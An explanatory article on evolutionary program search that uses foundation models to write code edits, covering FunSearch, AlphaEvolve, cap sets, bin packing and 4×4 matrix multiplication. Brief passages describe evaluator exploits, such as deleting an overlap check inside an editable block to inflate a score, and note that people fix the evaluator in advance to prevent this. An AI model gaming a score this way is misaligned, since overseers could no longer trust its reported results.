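# Evolutionary search with foundation models as mutation operators: fitness signals, human-set tasks and limits

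## How the search loop works

Evolutionary program search keeps a collection of programs, makes changed copies of them, runs and scores each copy, and draws the next parents mostly from the programs that scored well. Computer scientists have done this since the 1980s under the name genetic programming, and for most of that time the changes were random. Since about 2022, some systems have used a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to read the programs and write the changes. The model serves as the mutation operator, the part of the system that turns a parent program into a changed child. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). Both have found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve has also sped up parts of Google's computing.

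Some of these loops now rewrite the code of AI agents or the code that trains models, so their results are evidence about how far AI development could run without people. The strength of that evidence depends on what the model could change, what the score measured, and what people decided before the search began.

### A worked example

One of the test problems in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *OpenEvolve*, a set of slides by Sharma on an open-source system of the same kind, shows how the programs for this problem changed over a run.

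A packing is just 78 numbers: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. The search does not edit these numbers directly. It edits a program that outputs them, and a second piece of code, the evaluator, runs each candidate program, checks that its output is valid and returns a score. For circles with centres (x_i, y_i) and radii r_i, the checks are

r_i ≤ x_i ≤ 1 − r_i and r_i ≤ y_i ≤ 1 − r_i for every circle,

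√((x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)²) ≥ r_i + r_j for each of the 325 pairs.

If any check fails, the evaluator rejects the packing. Otherwise, the score, or fitness, is r_1 + r_2 + … + r_26.

Five rows of five circles with radius 0.1 fit in the square and score 2.5. A 26th circle, with radius 0.1(√2 − 1), or about 0.041, fits in the gap between four of them, so a score of about 2.541 can be reached by hand. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. AlphaEvolve reached roughly 2.635.

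### One turn of the loop

Someone first writes a starting program. Sharma's is a crude one that puts one circle in the middle of the square, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in an outer ring, with one left over. Every later turn follows the same steps, which Novikov and colleagues summarize in six lines of pseudocode.

The system draws a parent from the archive, its store of earlier candidates, along with a few other programs as inspiration. It then builds a prompt from the code and scores of all these programs, some text about the problem, and an instruction to propose an improvement. The model replies with an edit. In AlphaEvolve, an edit usually contains the exact lines to find and their replacements, so a reply here might change the inner ring's distance from the centre from 0.3 to 0.27. The system applies the edit and the evaluator runs the child. The child is useless if two circles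 now overlap, but if the packing is valid, the system files the child in the archive with its score and may pick it as a parent in a later turn. A candidate's lineage is the chain of parents leading to it from the starting program.

AlphaEvolve's model cannot test an edit before submitting it. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia (2026) contrast this with AVO, an Nvidia system in which a full coding agent performs each mutation. The agent reads documentation, compiles its code, runs benchmarks and fixes its mistakes before it submits a child program. This takes much more computation per mutation.

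In Sharma's run, the program from generation 10 places a large circle in the centre and packs six smaller ones around it in a hexagon. By generation 100, the program uses staggered rows instead of rings. The final program uses a standard numerical optimiser from SciPy, a scientific software library, to maximise the sum of the radii without letting circles overlap, instead of listing positions itself.

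After that last change, the loop was searching for programs that look for a packing rather than programs that state one. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) made such search programs their standard choice in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Calling a large model takes far more computation than nudging a coordinate and rescoring, so a loop that makes one call per packing can test relatively few. If the call instead produces a search program with, say, 100 seconds to run, that program can try millions of constructions, and its score is the best one it finds. The paper also gives a reason for searching among programs: many good mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, while the countless mediocre ones that trap an ordinary search often do not.

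### Random edits and learned edits

Editing was the weak point of classical genetic programming. Changing a program character by character allows far too many possible edits, nearly all of them nonsense. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that practitioners therefore restrict the edits by treating code as a tree instead of a string and letting the operator add or replace whole blocks, such as an if/else statement. Even then, a single discrete change to code often shifts its behaviour drastically, as Lehman, Jain and colleagues pointed out in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). In a neural network, by contrast, a small enough change to the weights (the numbers adjusted during training) has a small effect.

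Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, deleted, copied and swapped existing pieces of code at random in 22 programs and reran the programs' tests. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed, so roughly 63% did not. They presented this as surprising robustness, and it is surprising given the common view that software is brittle. But the versions that passed had only kept their tested behaviour, and a search needs versions that improve.

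Lehman and colleagues replaced the random operator with a model trained on code changes from GitHub, each paired with the programmer's short description. To compare the two, they planted up to five bugs, four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor, in a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They then tested whether a single edit could fix every bug. Random mutation's chance of success fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five, 100,000 trials produced no correct program. The model, small by today's standards at 300 million parameters, could still repair all five. The test suits the model, since programmers fix misnamed variables every day. But improving a packing also takes several changes that fit together, because enlarging one circle helps only if its neighbours move or shrink to make room.

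### Choosing the parents

A search that always edits its best program soon spends all its effort on one idea. A search that picks parents blindly ignores what it has learned. A common compromise makes the chance of picking program i depend on its score s_i:

p_i ∝ exp(s_i / T)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each value by the sum over all programs turns the values into probabilities. T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how strongly score affects selection. Suppose the archive holds three packing programs, with scores of 2.40, 2.50 and 2.60, and T = 0.1. The three exponentials are in the ratio 1 : e : e², or about 1 : 2.72 : 7.39. These add up to 11.11, so the selection chances are about 9%, 24% and 67%.

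| Score | T = 0.02 | T = 0.1 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | under 0.01% | 9% | 30% |
| 2.50 | 0.7% | 24% | 33% |
| 2.60 | 99.3% | 67% | 37% |

Raising the temperature T makes the search less greedy and brings selection closer to uniform random choice. The effect of a given T depends on the spread of the scores. Late in a run, when the leading programs differ by 0.001, a temperature of 0.1 gives them nearly equal chances of selection.

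Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied this rule in FunSearch to groups of programs with identical scores on every test input, then favoured shorter programs within the chosen group. They also lowered T steadily as programs accumulated and then raised it sharply, so that the search alternated between favouring high-scoring groups and sampling more widely.

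### Keeping the search varied and affordable

Learned edits tend to produce the same few program structures. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran chains of 300 edits in which every valid child became the next parent, whatever its score. They counted the distinct program structures each chain visited, ignoring details such as "left" versus "right". The median chain of model edits visited about 10, while random subtree replacement under the same conditions visited about 143. The prompt's wording had a large and unpredictable effect. One model visited about 140 structures when asked for "exploratory modifications", but fewer than two on average when asked for "a small mutation". The choice of model also mattered a great deal, and one reasoning model reached 225. The experiment used a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, so the figures may not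 carry over to Python. Still, the results explain why designers rarely rely on the model alone for variety.

A whole search can get stuck on a local optimum, a design that no small edit improves although better designs exist elsewhere. If every packing program in the archive arranges circles in rings, an edit that breaks up the rings will probably score worse at first and leave few descendants. Dividing the archive into islands, subpopulations that evolve mostly apart, helps guard against this because one island may develop rings while another tries rows. FunSearch picked an island at random for each turn. Every four hours it wiped the worse half of the islands and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports a trial with a single island on a hard combinatorial task, in which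 none of five runs found a complete solution, compared with two of five for the full system. This suggests that islands help, but five runs are too few to be confident.

MAP-Elites, introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), preserves variety differently. The user picks a few features and divides their ranges into cells, and the archive keeps the best solution found for each cell. In Mouret and Clune's example, a search for fast robots keeps the fastest one found for each combination of height and weight. Each step picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the solution in it, and measures the child's features and score. The child is stored in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. For programs, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and code complexity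 as examples of features.

MAP-Elites prevents the early loss of programs that score poorly but could lead to better ones. For example, a clumsy first packing program that calls a numerical optimiser might score 2.41 when hand-placed layouts already score 2.50. A ranking by score alone would soon drop it. In a map with a separate cell for longer programs, it can survive, and a descendant with a better starting layout may overtake everything else. How well this protection works depends on the features that define the cells, which people choose. AlphaEvolve's archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites and islands.

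Staged evaluation keeps a search from spending as much computing time on broken candidates as on promising ones. The evaluator runs quick tests first and longer ones only on candidates that pass. In the packing example, a one-second run could confirm that the program returns 26 circles inside the square, before a 100-second run gives its optimiser time to find the best packing it can. If 600 of 1,000 candidates fail the quick test, the total falls from 100,000 seconds to 41,000. Novikov and colleagues, whose system can spend around 100 hours of computing on one candidate, call this an evaluation cascade. The risk is that a program that starts slowly but finishes well may never reach the long test.

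### One fixed score, or open-ended search

The search described so far optimizes a single score, and in the packing problem that score has an upper limit. Open-ended search instead aims to keep producing novel and useful results with no fixed end point. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended, for a given observer, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable.

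The observer watches the artifacts arrive and tries to predict later ones. Its error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts is ℓ(t, T). The sequence is novel if, for any fixed t, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict: for every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E is the expected value. The sequence is learnable if seeing more of the history makes any given later artifact easier to predict: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

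Novelty and learnability are both needed, because each rules out cases the other would allow. Random static on a television is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer has worked out the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it stays novel, but the observer can't use past channels to predict the next. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on who is observing it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues cite an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month. They call such a system finitely open-ended.

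By this standard, the circle search stops being open-ended early, because once its programs call a good optimiser, later gains are tiny adjustments to a familiar layout. A search with a fixed objective can stay open-ended, though. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, as open-ended within its narrow domain. Its objective was always to win, but it trained against itself, so its opponent kept improving. Lehman and colleagues define a stricter standard, strong open-endedness, which requires that a process's products would still be growing more interesting after a million years. In 2022 they knew of no algorithm that came close to meeting it.

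### What a loop can change

People use the word "self-improvement" for loops that change very different things.

| What the loop changes | What a successful run produces | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| A solution program | A better program for one task | The model and any agent built on it |
| An agent's scaffold | Better prompts, tools or workflow around a model | The model's weights |
| A model's weights | A model that behaves differently | Most of the process that designed and trained it |
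| The whole process that yields a successor model | A new foundation model to replace the one doing the work | In principle, nothing |

The packing search changes a solution program and leaves the model that proposes the edits unchanged. EvoSkill, another system in the University of Virginia notes, changes a scaffold, the code and instructions that turn a model into an agent. It wrote new instruction files for a coding agent and raised the agent's accuracy on questions about US Treasury documents from 60.6% to 67.9% with the same underlying model. Changing a model's weights requires training. Lehman and colleagues' method included a separate component that trained the mutation model further on its own successful edits.

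A successor model is a foundation model with newly trained weights, meant to replace the current one. Producing one involves choosing data, designing the network, training it, testing the result and deciding whether it is good enough. A loop over that whole process would need a training run, or a trustworthy small-scale substitute, to score each candidate. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the model that supplies its edits, but it did so by producing a faster piece of code, which is a solution program rather than a successor model.

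### What people fix in advance

Before an ordinary run starts, people choose the task, the evaluator, the starting program, the code the model may edit and the budget. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers provide working code and their own evaluation metrics. In AlphaEvolve, special comments mark the blocks the model may edit, and the rest of the code stays unchanged. If the overlap check were inside an editable block, the quickest way to get a high score would be to delete it.

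These choices also set the search space, meaning the solutions a search can reach. Sharma warns users to consider which existing libraries to allow and at what level of abstraction to search. The final packing program in his own example depends on SciPy, so a ban on outside libraries would have excluded that approach. The budget limits both model calls and evaluator time, and Georgiev and colleagues note that the two grow together when each evaluation has a fixed time limit. A thousand candidates at 100 seconds each take about 28 hours on one processor.

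People seldom get all this right at the first attempt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It describes an inner loop, in which the system proposes and scores programs, and an outer loop, in which a person reads the results and rewrites the problem. Sometimes the person rewrites it to stop an evaluator exploit, a program that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the task. At other times the person changes the approach. For example, experienced users who wanted many spheres to touch a central sphere without overlapping did better when they asked for a time-limited search that improved the arrangement and the search method together, rather than for the arrangement itself.

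## FunSearch: language models replace random mutation

Two early systems set the pattern for using a foundation model as the mutation operator. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues, then at OpenAI, evolved programs that build simulated walking robots. In December 2023, Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which applied a similar method to open problems in mathematics and improved on some of the best results known.

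### Evolving walking robots

Lehman and colleagues named their method Evolution through Large Models. They tested it in Sodarace, a two-dimensional simulator of robots made of point masses joined by springs. Some of the springs oscillate, which makes the robot move. Each candidate is a Python program that lists the masses and springs. The evaluator runs the program, simulates the robot on flat ground for a fixed time, and returns the distance it travelled.

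The mutation operator was the editing model described earlier, prompted with one of three stock descriptions of the change, chosen at random, such as "Small change to make_walker function". The model had seen no Sodarace programs in training. The archive was a MAP-Elites grid of 1,728 cells, with 12 divisions each for height, width and mass. Each run started from one crude hand-written robot and evaluated 1,024,000 children. Runs from nearly every starting robot filled most of the grid.

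Training the model further on the edits accepted into the grid raised the share of its edits that produced working code, although early trials of repeated rounds of this training showed diminishing returns. The team also used the evolved robots as training data for a second model, which learned to design different robots for different terrains.

The score had a weakness, because it measured distance on only one surface and so did not select for robots that could walk on others. Descendants of one starting program, a ring of masses around a centre, travelled far, but their chaotic movement seemed to work only on flat ground, so the team left them out of the later training.

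Lehman and colleagues compared the model with random mutation in the bug-fixing test described earlier, not in the robot experiment. They had tuned the random operator by hand and limited it to the kind of swap that the repairs needed. A second test used a quadratic formula with one or two wrong signs. Adding the second error sharply reduced random mutation's success rate but did not change the model's. Both tests measured the repair of familiar code, so they did not show whether learned edits would also outperform random ones in a long search for something new.

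*Language Model Crossover* (2023) showed that a specially trained editing model was unnecessary. It put several parent programs into the prompt of an ordinary code model and used the model's continuation as the child. On the same walking robots, more parents in the prompt generally gave better results. FunSearch builds its prompts in much the same way.

### One function inside a fixed program

A FunSearch user writes a complete program, called the skeleton, and marks one function in it for the search to evolve. The rest of the skeleton never changes. The best-known use of FunSearch is the search for large cap sets.

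The cap set problem concerns strings of n digits, called vectors, in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. For example, 000, 001 and 002 form a line, and so do 012, 120 and 201. A cap set is a collection of vectors that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for each n. The card game SET corresponds to n = 4. Each card has four features with three possible values each, and a cap set is a group of cards with no valid "set" among them.

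The skeleton builds a cap set greedily. It calls the priority function on each vector, sorts the vectors from highest to lowest priority, and adds each one in turn unless it would complete a line. The evaluator's score is the size of the resulting set. FunSearch evolves only the priority function, which starts out returning 0 for every vector.

There are 27 three-digit vectors. If all the priorities are 0, the skeleton tries the vectors in numerical order. It adds 000 and 001, rejects 002 because it would complete a line, adds 010 and 011, and ends with the eight vectors made of 0s and 1s. A slightly more complex function finds a larger set by giving a vector xyz priority 1 if z equals the remainder of x² + y² after division by 3, and priority 0 otherwise.

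| Priority function | Vectors the skeleton accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every vector | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | 8 |
| 1 if z = x² + y² (mod 3), otherwise 0 | 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212, 222 | 9 |

The largest possible cap set for n = 3 has size nine. The skeleton checks for lines, so any set it returns is a valid cap set, whatever numbers the priority function gives. A bad function can only produce a small cap set or crash.

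People therefore supplied the problem, the skeleton, the evaluator and the starting function. The skeleton mattered a great deal. On a related problem, results were much worse when Romera-Paredes and colleagues had the model write code that output the whole ordered list of vectors instead of a priority for each vector.

### Prompts, islands and parallel workers

For each prompt, FunSearch draws two programs from one island. It labels the lower-scoring one `priority_v0` and the other `priority_v1`, then adds the first line of an empty function called `priority_v2`. The model completes this function, and the numbering suggests that the new version should improve on the previous two. The main experiments used Codey, a publicly available code model from Google, with no extra training on these problems.

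The prompt leaves out the evaluator and the greedy algorithm. In a critical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, New York University computer scientist Davis (2024) argued that the model showed remarkably shallow mathematical understanding, since it wrote variations on a function millions of times without being told the problem. This is slightly too strong, because the cap-set function carries a one-line description that mentions the cap set. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree about the model's role. They describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain interesting ideas but mostly improve only marginally on their parents. Selection over many rounds turned those small gains into discoveries.

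The default setup had ten islands, and each child joined its parents' island. The islands resembled ten small experiments, and the periodic resets cut the weaker ones short.

Three kinds of worker ran at the same time without waiting for one another. A database stored the programs and built prompts, 15 samplers ran the model, and about 140 evaluators tested its output. The samplers needed expensive accelerator chips, but the evaluators ran on ordinary processors. For cap sets, each test had a limit of 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory, and FunSearch discarded any program that crashed, exceeded a limit or gave an invalid result.

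Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that an experiment with two million samples from StarCoder, an open model, would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud.

### The record in eight dimensions

Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 vectors, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496. FunSearch found one with 512, compared with 256 from the starting function. FunSearch also matched the best known sizes for n = 3 to 7. The earlier record for n = 8 came from combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way, whereas FunSearch's program built the larger set directly.

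The results took on the order of a million model samples. Only 4 of 140 runs, about 3%, found a cap set of size 512 in eight dimensions.

FunSearch succeeded more reliably on other tasks. All 15 runs on admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones, improved on the best previous bound. One of these tasks also included a comparison with random mutation, which the robot experiment lacked. The target was an admissible set of 3,003 vectors, the same as in the single-island trial described earlier. The full system with Codey found it in two of five runs. StarCoder never found it in five runs, but still beat the earlier bound. Random mutation stalled at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs.

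Romera-Paredes and colleagues also helped the random operator by designing its edits with FunSearch's best programs in mind and repeatedly adding missing operations by hand. The operator still did better than they expected, which they took as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolutionary selection contribute.

In their announcement on Google DeepMind's website, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) described FunSearch's results as the first discoveries made with large language models on open problems in the mathematical sciences. Davis called the excitement unwarranted and saw no clear case that FunSearch had contributed more to mathematics than earlier AI tools had. These positions are compatible, because anyone can check that the 512 vectors contain no line, but that check does not show how much the discovery matters.

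### What people learned from the code

The program was more useful than a list of the 512 eight-digit strings for understanding why the strings form a cap set. Its priorities depended heavily on whether certain pairs of positions held the same digit, which the researchers called reflections. The order in which the skeleton had added the vectors also helped, because the first 128 contained no zeros. The researchers used these clues to describe the set directly as four groups of 128 vectors, each with its own rule. This description closely resembles that of a famous cap set in six dimensions, which may help mathematicians to generalise it.

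Reading code was even more useful in the work on admissible sets. As n grows, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ for some constant C. Before FunSearch, mathematicians had proved that C is at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. FunSearch found a 12-digit admissible set that raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

The researchers then tried to learn how its program worked by running the search again with a tiny penalty for every high-priority vector that the skeleton had to reject. They hoped that a function that described the set more tightly would be easier to read. The new program used each position's number only through its remainder after division by four, which sorted the 12 positions into four groups of three. Rotating the digits within a group left a vector's priority unchanged. The researchers checked that the finished set had the same symmetry, since the skeleton could have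 broken it by rejecting some vectors.

They next rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets. This shrank the search space enough to make larger sets feasible and raised the bound to 2.2202, the biggest improvement in 20 years, though still far from 2.756. A program of a few lines generates the final set of 237,984 vectors. Someone with only a list of the vectors could have tested it for symmetry, but would first have had to guess which positions belonged together. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise attributes the discoveries to programs that captured the structure of the search space, rather than to a raw set of points.

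Davis considered this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gave nearly all the credit for it to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team. He pointed out that it could not have happened with a system whose workings were opaque. FunSearch's best bound thus depended on a person understanding an intermediate result and changing the search.

### Online bin packing

FunSearch also addressed a practical problem, online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two simple rules are common. First fit uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit uses the fullest bin that can still hold the item. The skeleton puts each item in the bin with the highest priority, and FunSearch evolved the function that sets the priorities, starting from best fit.

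The table shows how far the number of bins used exceeds a theoretical minimum, as a percentage. An online method usually cannot reach that minimum. The OR sets are standard benchmarks, and the Weibull sets have item sizes similar to those in many real scheduling problems.

| Rule | OR1, 120 items | OR4, 1,000 items | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
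| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

The evolved rules generally use the tightest bin only when the item fills it almost completely. In the OR sets, bins hold 150 units and items range from 20 to 100. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 58 units left and another has 90. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 18, which is too small for any item, whereas using the second bin would leave a usable gap of 50.

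All ten runs on the Weibull data beat both first fit and best fit, so this result did not depend on a lucky run. The rule for the OR sets also improved on larger problems, although the search had scored candidates only on 120-item problems. But first fit and best fit are general-purpose rules, while FunSearch tuned its rules on items drawn from the same distributions as the test items, so the gains might shrink if the mix of sizes changed. The 0.03% figure also comes from a single test problem.

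### The limits AlphaEvolve set out to remove

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that measures partial progress, and a skeleton with one part that can evolve separately. Theorem proving did not meet these conditions because they saw no clear way to give partial credit to an unfinished proof.

Researchers still use the method on problems that do qualify. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) applies it to sorting whole numbers into classes so that no class contains two different numbers and their sum. It also keeps the greedy solver and evaluator fixed and evolves only a priority function. *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (2025) needed an extra step to remove functions with duplicate outputs, because without it the search found no function that matched the code sizes researchers believe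 are optimal. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) provides an open implementation that can mix several models in one run and evolve functions other than priority functions.

Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) presented AlphaEvolve as a way past several limits of FunSearch. FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, optimised a single score, and needed evaluations that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. It used millions of samples from small models, gained nothing from larger ones, and gave the model little context beyond earlier solutions. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files in any language, can work with thousands of samples, and improves with stronger models and richer prompts. It still needs an automatic evaluator, which excludes tasks that require experiments by hand.

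## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs and Google's own computing

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. By then, one of the programs it had evolved had been running in Google's data centres for over a year. Other code produced by AlphaEvolve helps train Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's edits.

### One iteration in detail

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small image classifier. The user's file contains the code that builds and trains a neural network, with the editable blocks marked. A function outside those blocks scores the result.

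AlphaEvolve then assembles a prompt. The prompt in the example includes an instruction to act as an expert software developer and an earlier program that classified 79.6% of images correctly. The program to improve, which reached 86.2%, comes next, followed by the rules for writing edits and a request for a new idea.

The model outputs a note that the network is too small, along with two proposed edits. One replaces the network's three main blocks of layers with six. The other replaces Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step to make the network less likely to memorise its training images. Each edit is a search-and-replace block, so the model can change a few lines in a file of several hundred without copying out the rest. The system applies both edits, and the evaluator trains the changed network and returns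 its scores to the database.

Users can add equations, code or whole research papers to the prompt. They can also supply alternative wordings, and the system picks among them at random, which makes the replies more varied. In an option called meta prompt evolution, the model writes some of the instructions, and AlphaEvolve evolves them in a separate database, much as it evolves programs.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash for most suggestions and the slower but stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The user can have the evaluator return several scores, which Novikov and colleagues found often helped even when only one score mattered. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so the prompts contain more varied examples.

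Model calls and evaluations run at the same time on separate machines. A single evaluation can also be split across machines, which saves time when a good program is many edits away from the first. Suppose each evaluation takes 100 hours of computing and the best program is 15 edits away. With one machine per evaluation, evaluating those edits in sequence takes at least 62 days. If 100 machines share each evaluation evenly, it takes about 15 hours.

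### What happened when parts were removed

Novikov and colleagues tested the design with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. The two test tasks were finding faster ways to multiply matrices and arranging spheres so that as many as possible touch a central one.

| Part removed | What the system did instead | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
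| Context | Left explicit information about the problem out of the prompt | Both |
| Meta prompts | Used no instructions written by the model | Matrices |
| Whole-file editing | Evolved only the loss function, which measures the error to reduce | Matrices |
| Strong models | Used a single small model | Matrices |

Every removal made the results worse, and the paper calls each part's contribution significant. It plots a combined score against computing used, averaged over three runs, but doesn't give the losses in units such as extra multiplications. The version without evolution was a weak baseline because it could never build on a good program it had found. Its poor results show that feedback helps, but a much simpler way of reusing good programs might have helped as much as evolution did.

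AlphaEvolve needs far fewer model samples than FunSearch, a drop that Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, called remarkable and unexpected. The ablations partly explain it. Stronger models and richer prompts both improved results, though the tests did not measure how many samples each saved. Davis also asked Google DeepMind to publish the human time, number of attempts and computing behind its results, including the unsuccessful ones. The AlphaEvolve paper gives no totals for these, so nobody outside Google can work out what a typical discovery required.

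### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The result that drew the most attention was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, used 49.

The saving starts with smaller matrices. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his products are

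p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top-right entry of the answer. That entry still took two multiplications, but each product also helps to compute another entry. This reuse removes one multiplication overall but requires more additions.

Strassen's method also works when the entries are matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. Larger matrices can be split more times, and a small saving at each level compounds.

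| Matrix size | Multiplications, Strassen | Multiplications, 48-scheme | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 | 2.0% |
| 64 × 64 | 117,649 | 110,592 | 6.0% |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 13.8 billion | 12.2 billion | 11.6% |

For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as about n^2.807 with Strassen's method (the exponent is log₄ 49) and about n^2.792 with the new one (log₄ 48).

A scheme of this kind is a table of numbers. Each of the 48 products needs 16 coefficients for combining the entries of A, 16 for combining the entries of B, and 16 for placing the product in the answer. The resulting 2,304 numbers must satisfy a large set of equations exactly. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these numbers instead of writing them down directly. It started from a standard method that makes random guesses and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error.

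The evaluator ran each search program from many random starting points. The score combined the fewest multiplications the program had reached with the share of starts that reached that number, so a program could score higher by becoming more reliable before it broke a record. The evaluator rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number to make sure that solutions were exact.

The evolved program differs from the original in many places. It adds random noise that fades over time, penalises coefficients that are far from whole or half numbers, and periodically tightens and loosens a limit on large values. Novikov and colleagues traced these changes to 15 successive mutations. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes. For some sizes the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program, but the 4×4 result came from a simple starting program.

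### Earlier and better schemes

The claim that this was the first improvement in 56 years needs some qualification, because people had already multiplied 4×4 matrices with fewer than 48 multiplications. Rosowski (2019), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, gave a method that takes 46, and credited earlier authors with one that takes as few but also divides by 2. Methods of this type rely on identities such as

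a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of A and b₁b₂ only on a column of B, so each can be reused for many entries. The identity requires b₂a₂ to equal a₂b₂, which is true of ordinary numbers but usually not of matrices, so the trick fails when the entries are blocks. Novikov and colleagues mention in a footnote that they exclude such methods because these cannot be applied recursively.

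In 2022, AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system built only for matrix multiplication, found a recursive scheme with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's claim therefore concerns recursive schemes for complex numbers, which include the real numbers. Even there, AlphaEvolve may not have been first, because *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) notes that a similar result had been announced before.

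The same paper removed a practical weakness. AlphaEvolve's scheme used complex coefficients even when both matrices were real. Davis pointed out that one complex multiplication costs three real ones, so the true count for real matrices would lie somewhere between 50 and 144. Dumas and colleagues got rid of the complex numbers with a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W,

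so every scheme belongs to a large family of equivalent schemes with the same number of multiplications. They found a member of AlphaEvolve's family that has only rational coefficients. It works in any number system that allows division by 2.

| Scheme | Multiplications | Where it works | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | Any number system | Yes |
| Rosowski | 46 | Only where xy = yx | No |
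| AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | Wherever division by 2 is possible | Yes |

Additions take time too. The first rational scheme needed 315 additions and other simple operations. By October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, had reduced this to 204. Multiplying two large n × n matrices then takes about 7.375 n^2.7925 operations, compared with 6 n^2.8074 for the Strassen–Winograd algorithm, a version of Strassen's method with fewer additions. Because the new scheme has a smaller exponent but a larger constant, on these figures it uses fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a million rows.

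Both methods need fewer operations if the matrices are first converted into a special encoding. The constants become about 5.667 and 5, which lowers the break-even point to around 4,500 rows, not counting the operations needed for the conversion. The scheme is a mathematical advance, but Google's savings in computing came from changes to ordinary engineering code.

### Four results inside Google

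| Target | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | The rule then in use | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered, on average |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | A rule designed by experts | Kernel 23% faster on average; Gemini's training time down 1% |
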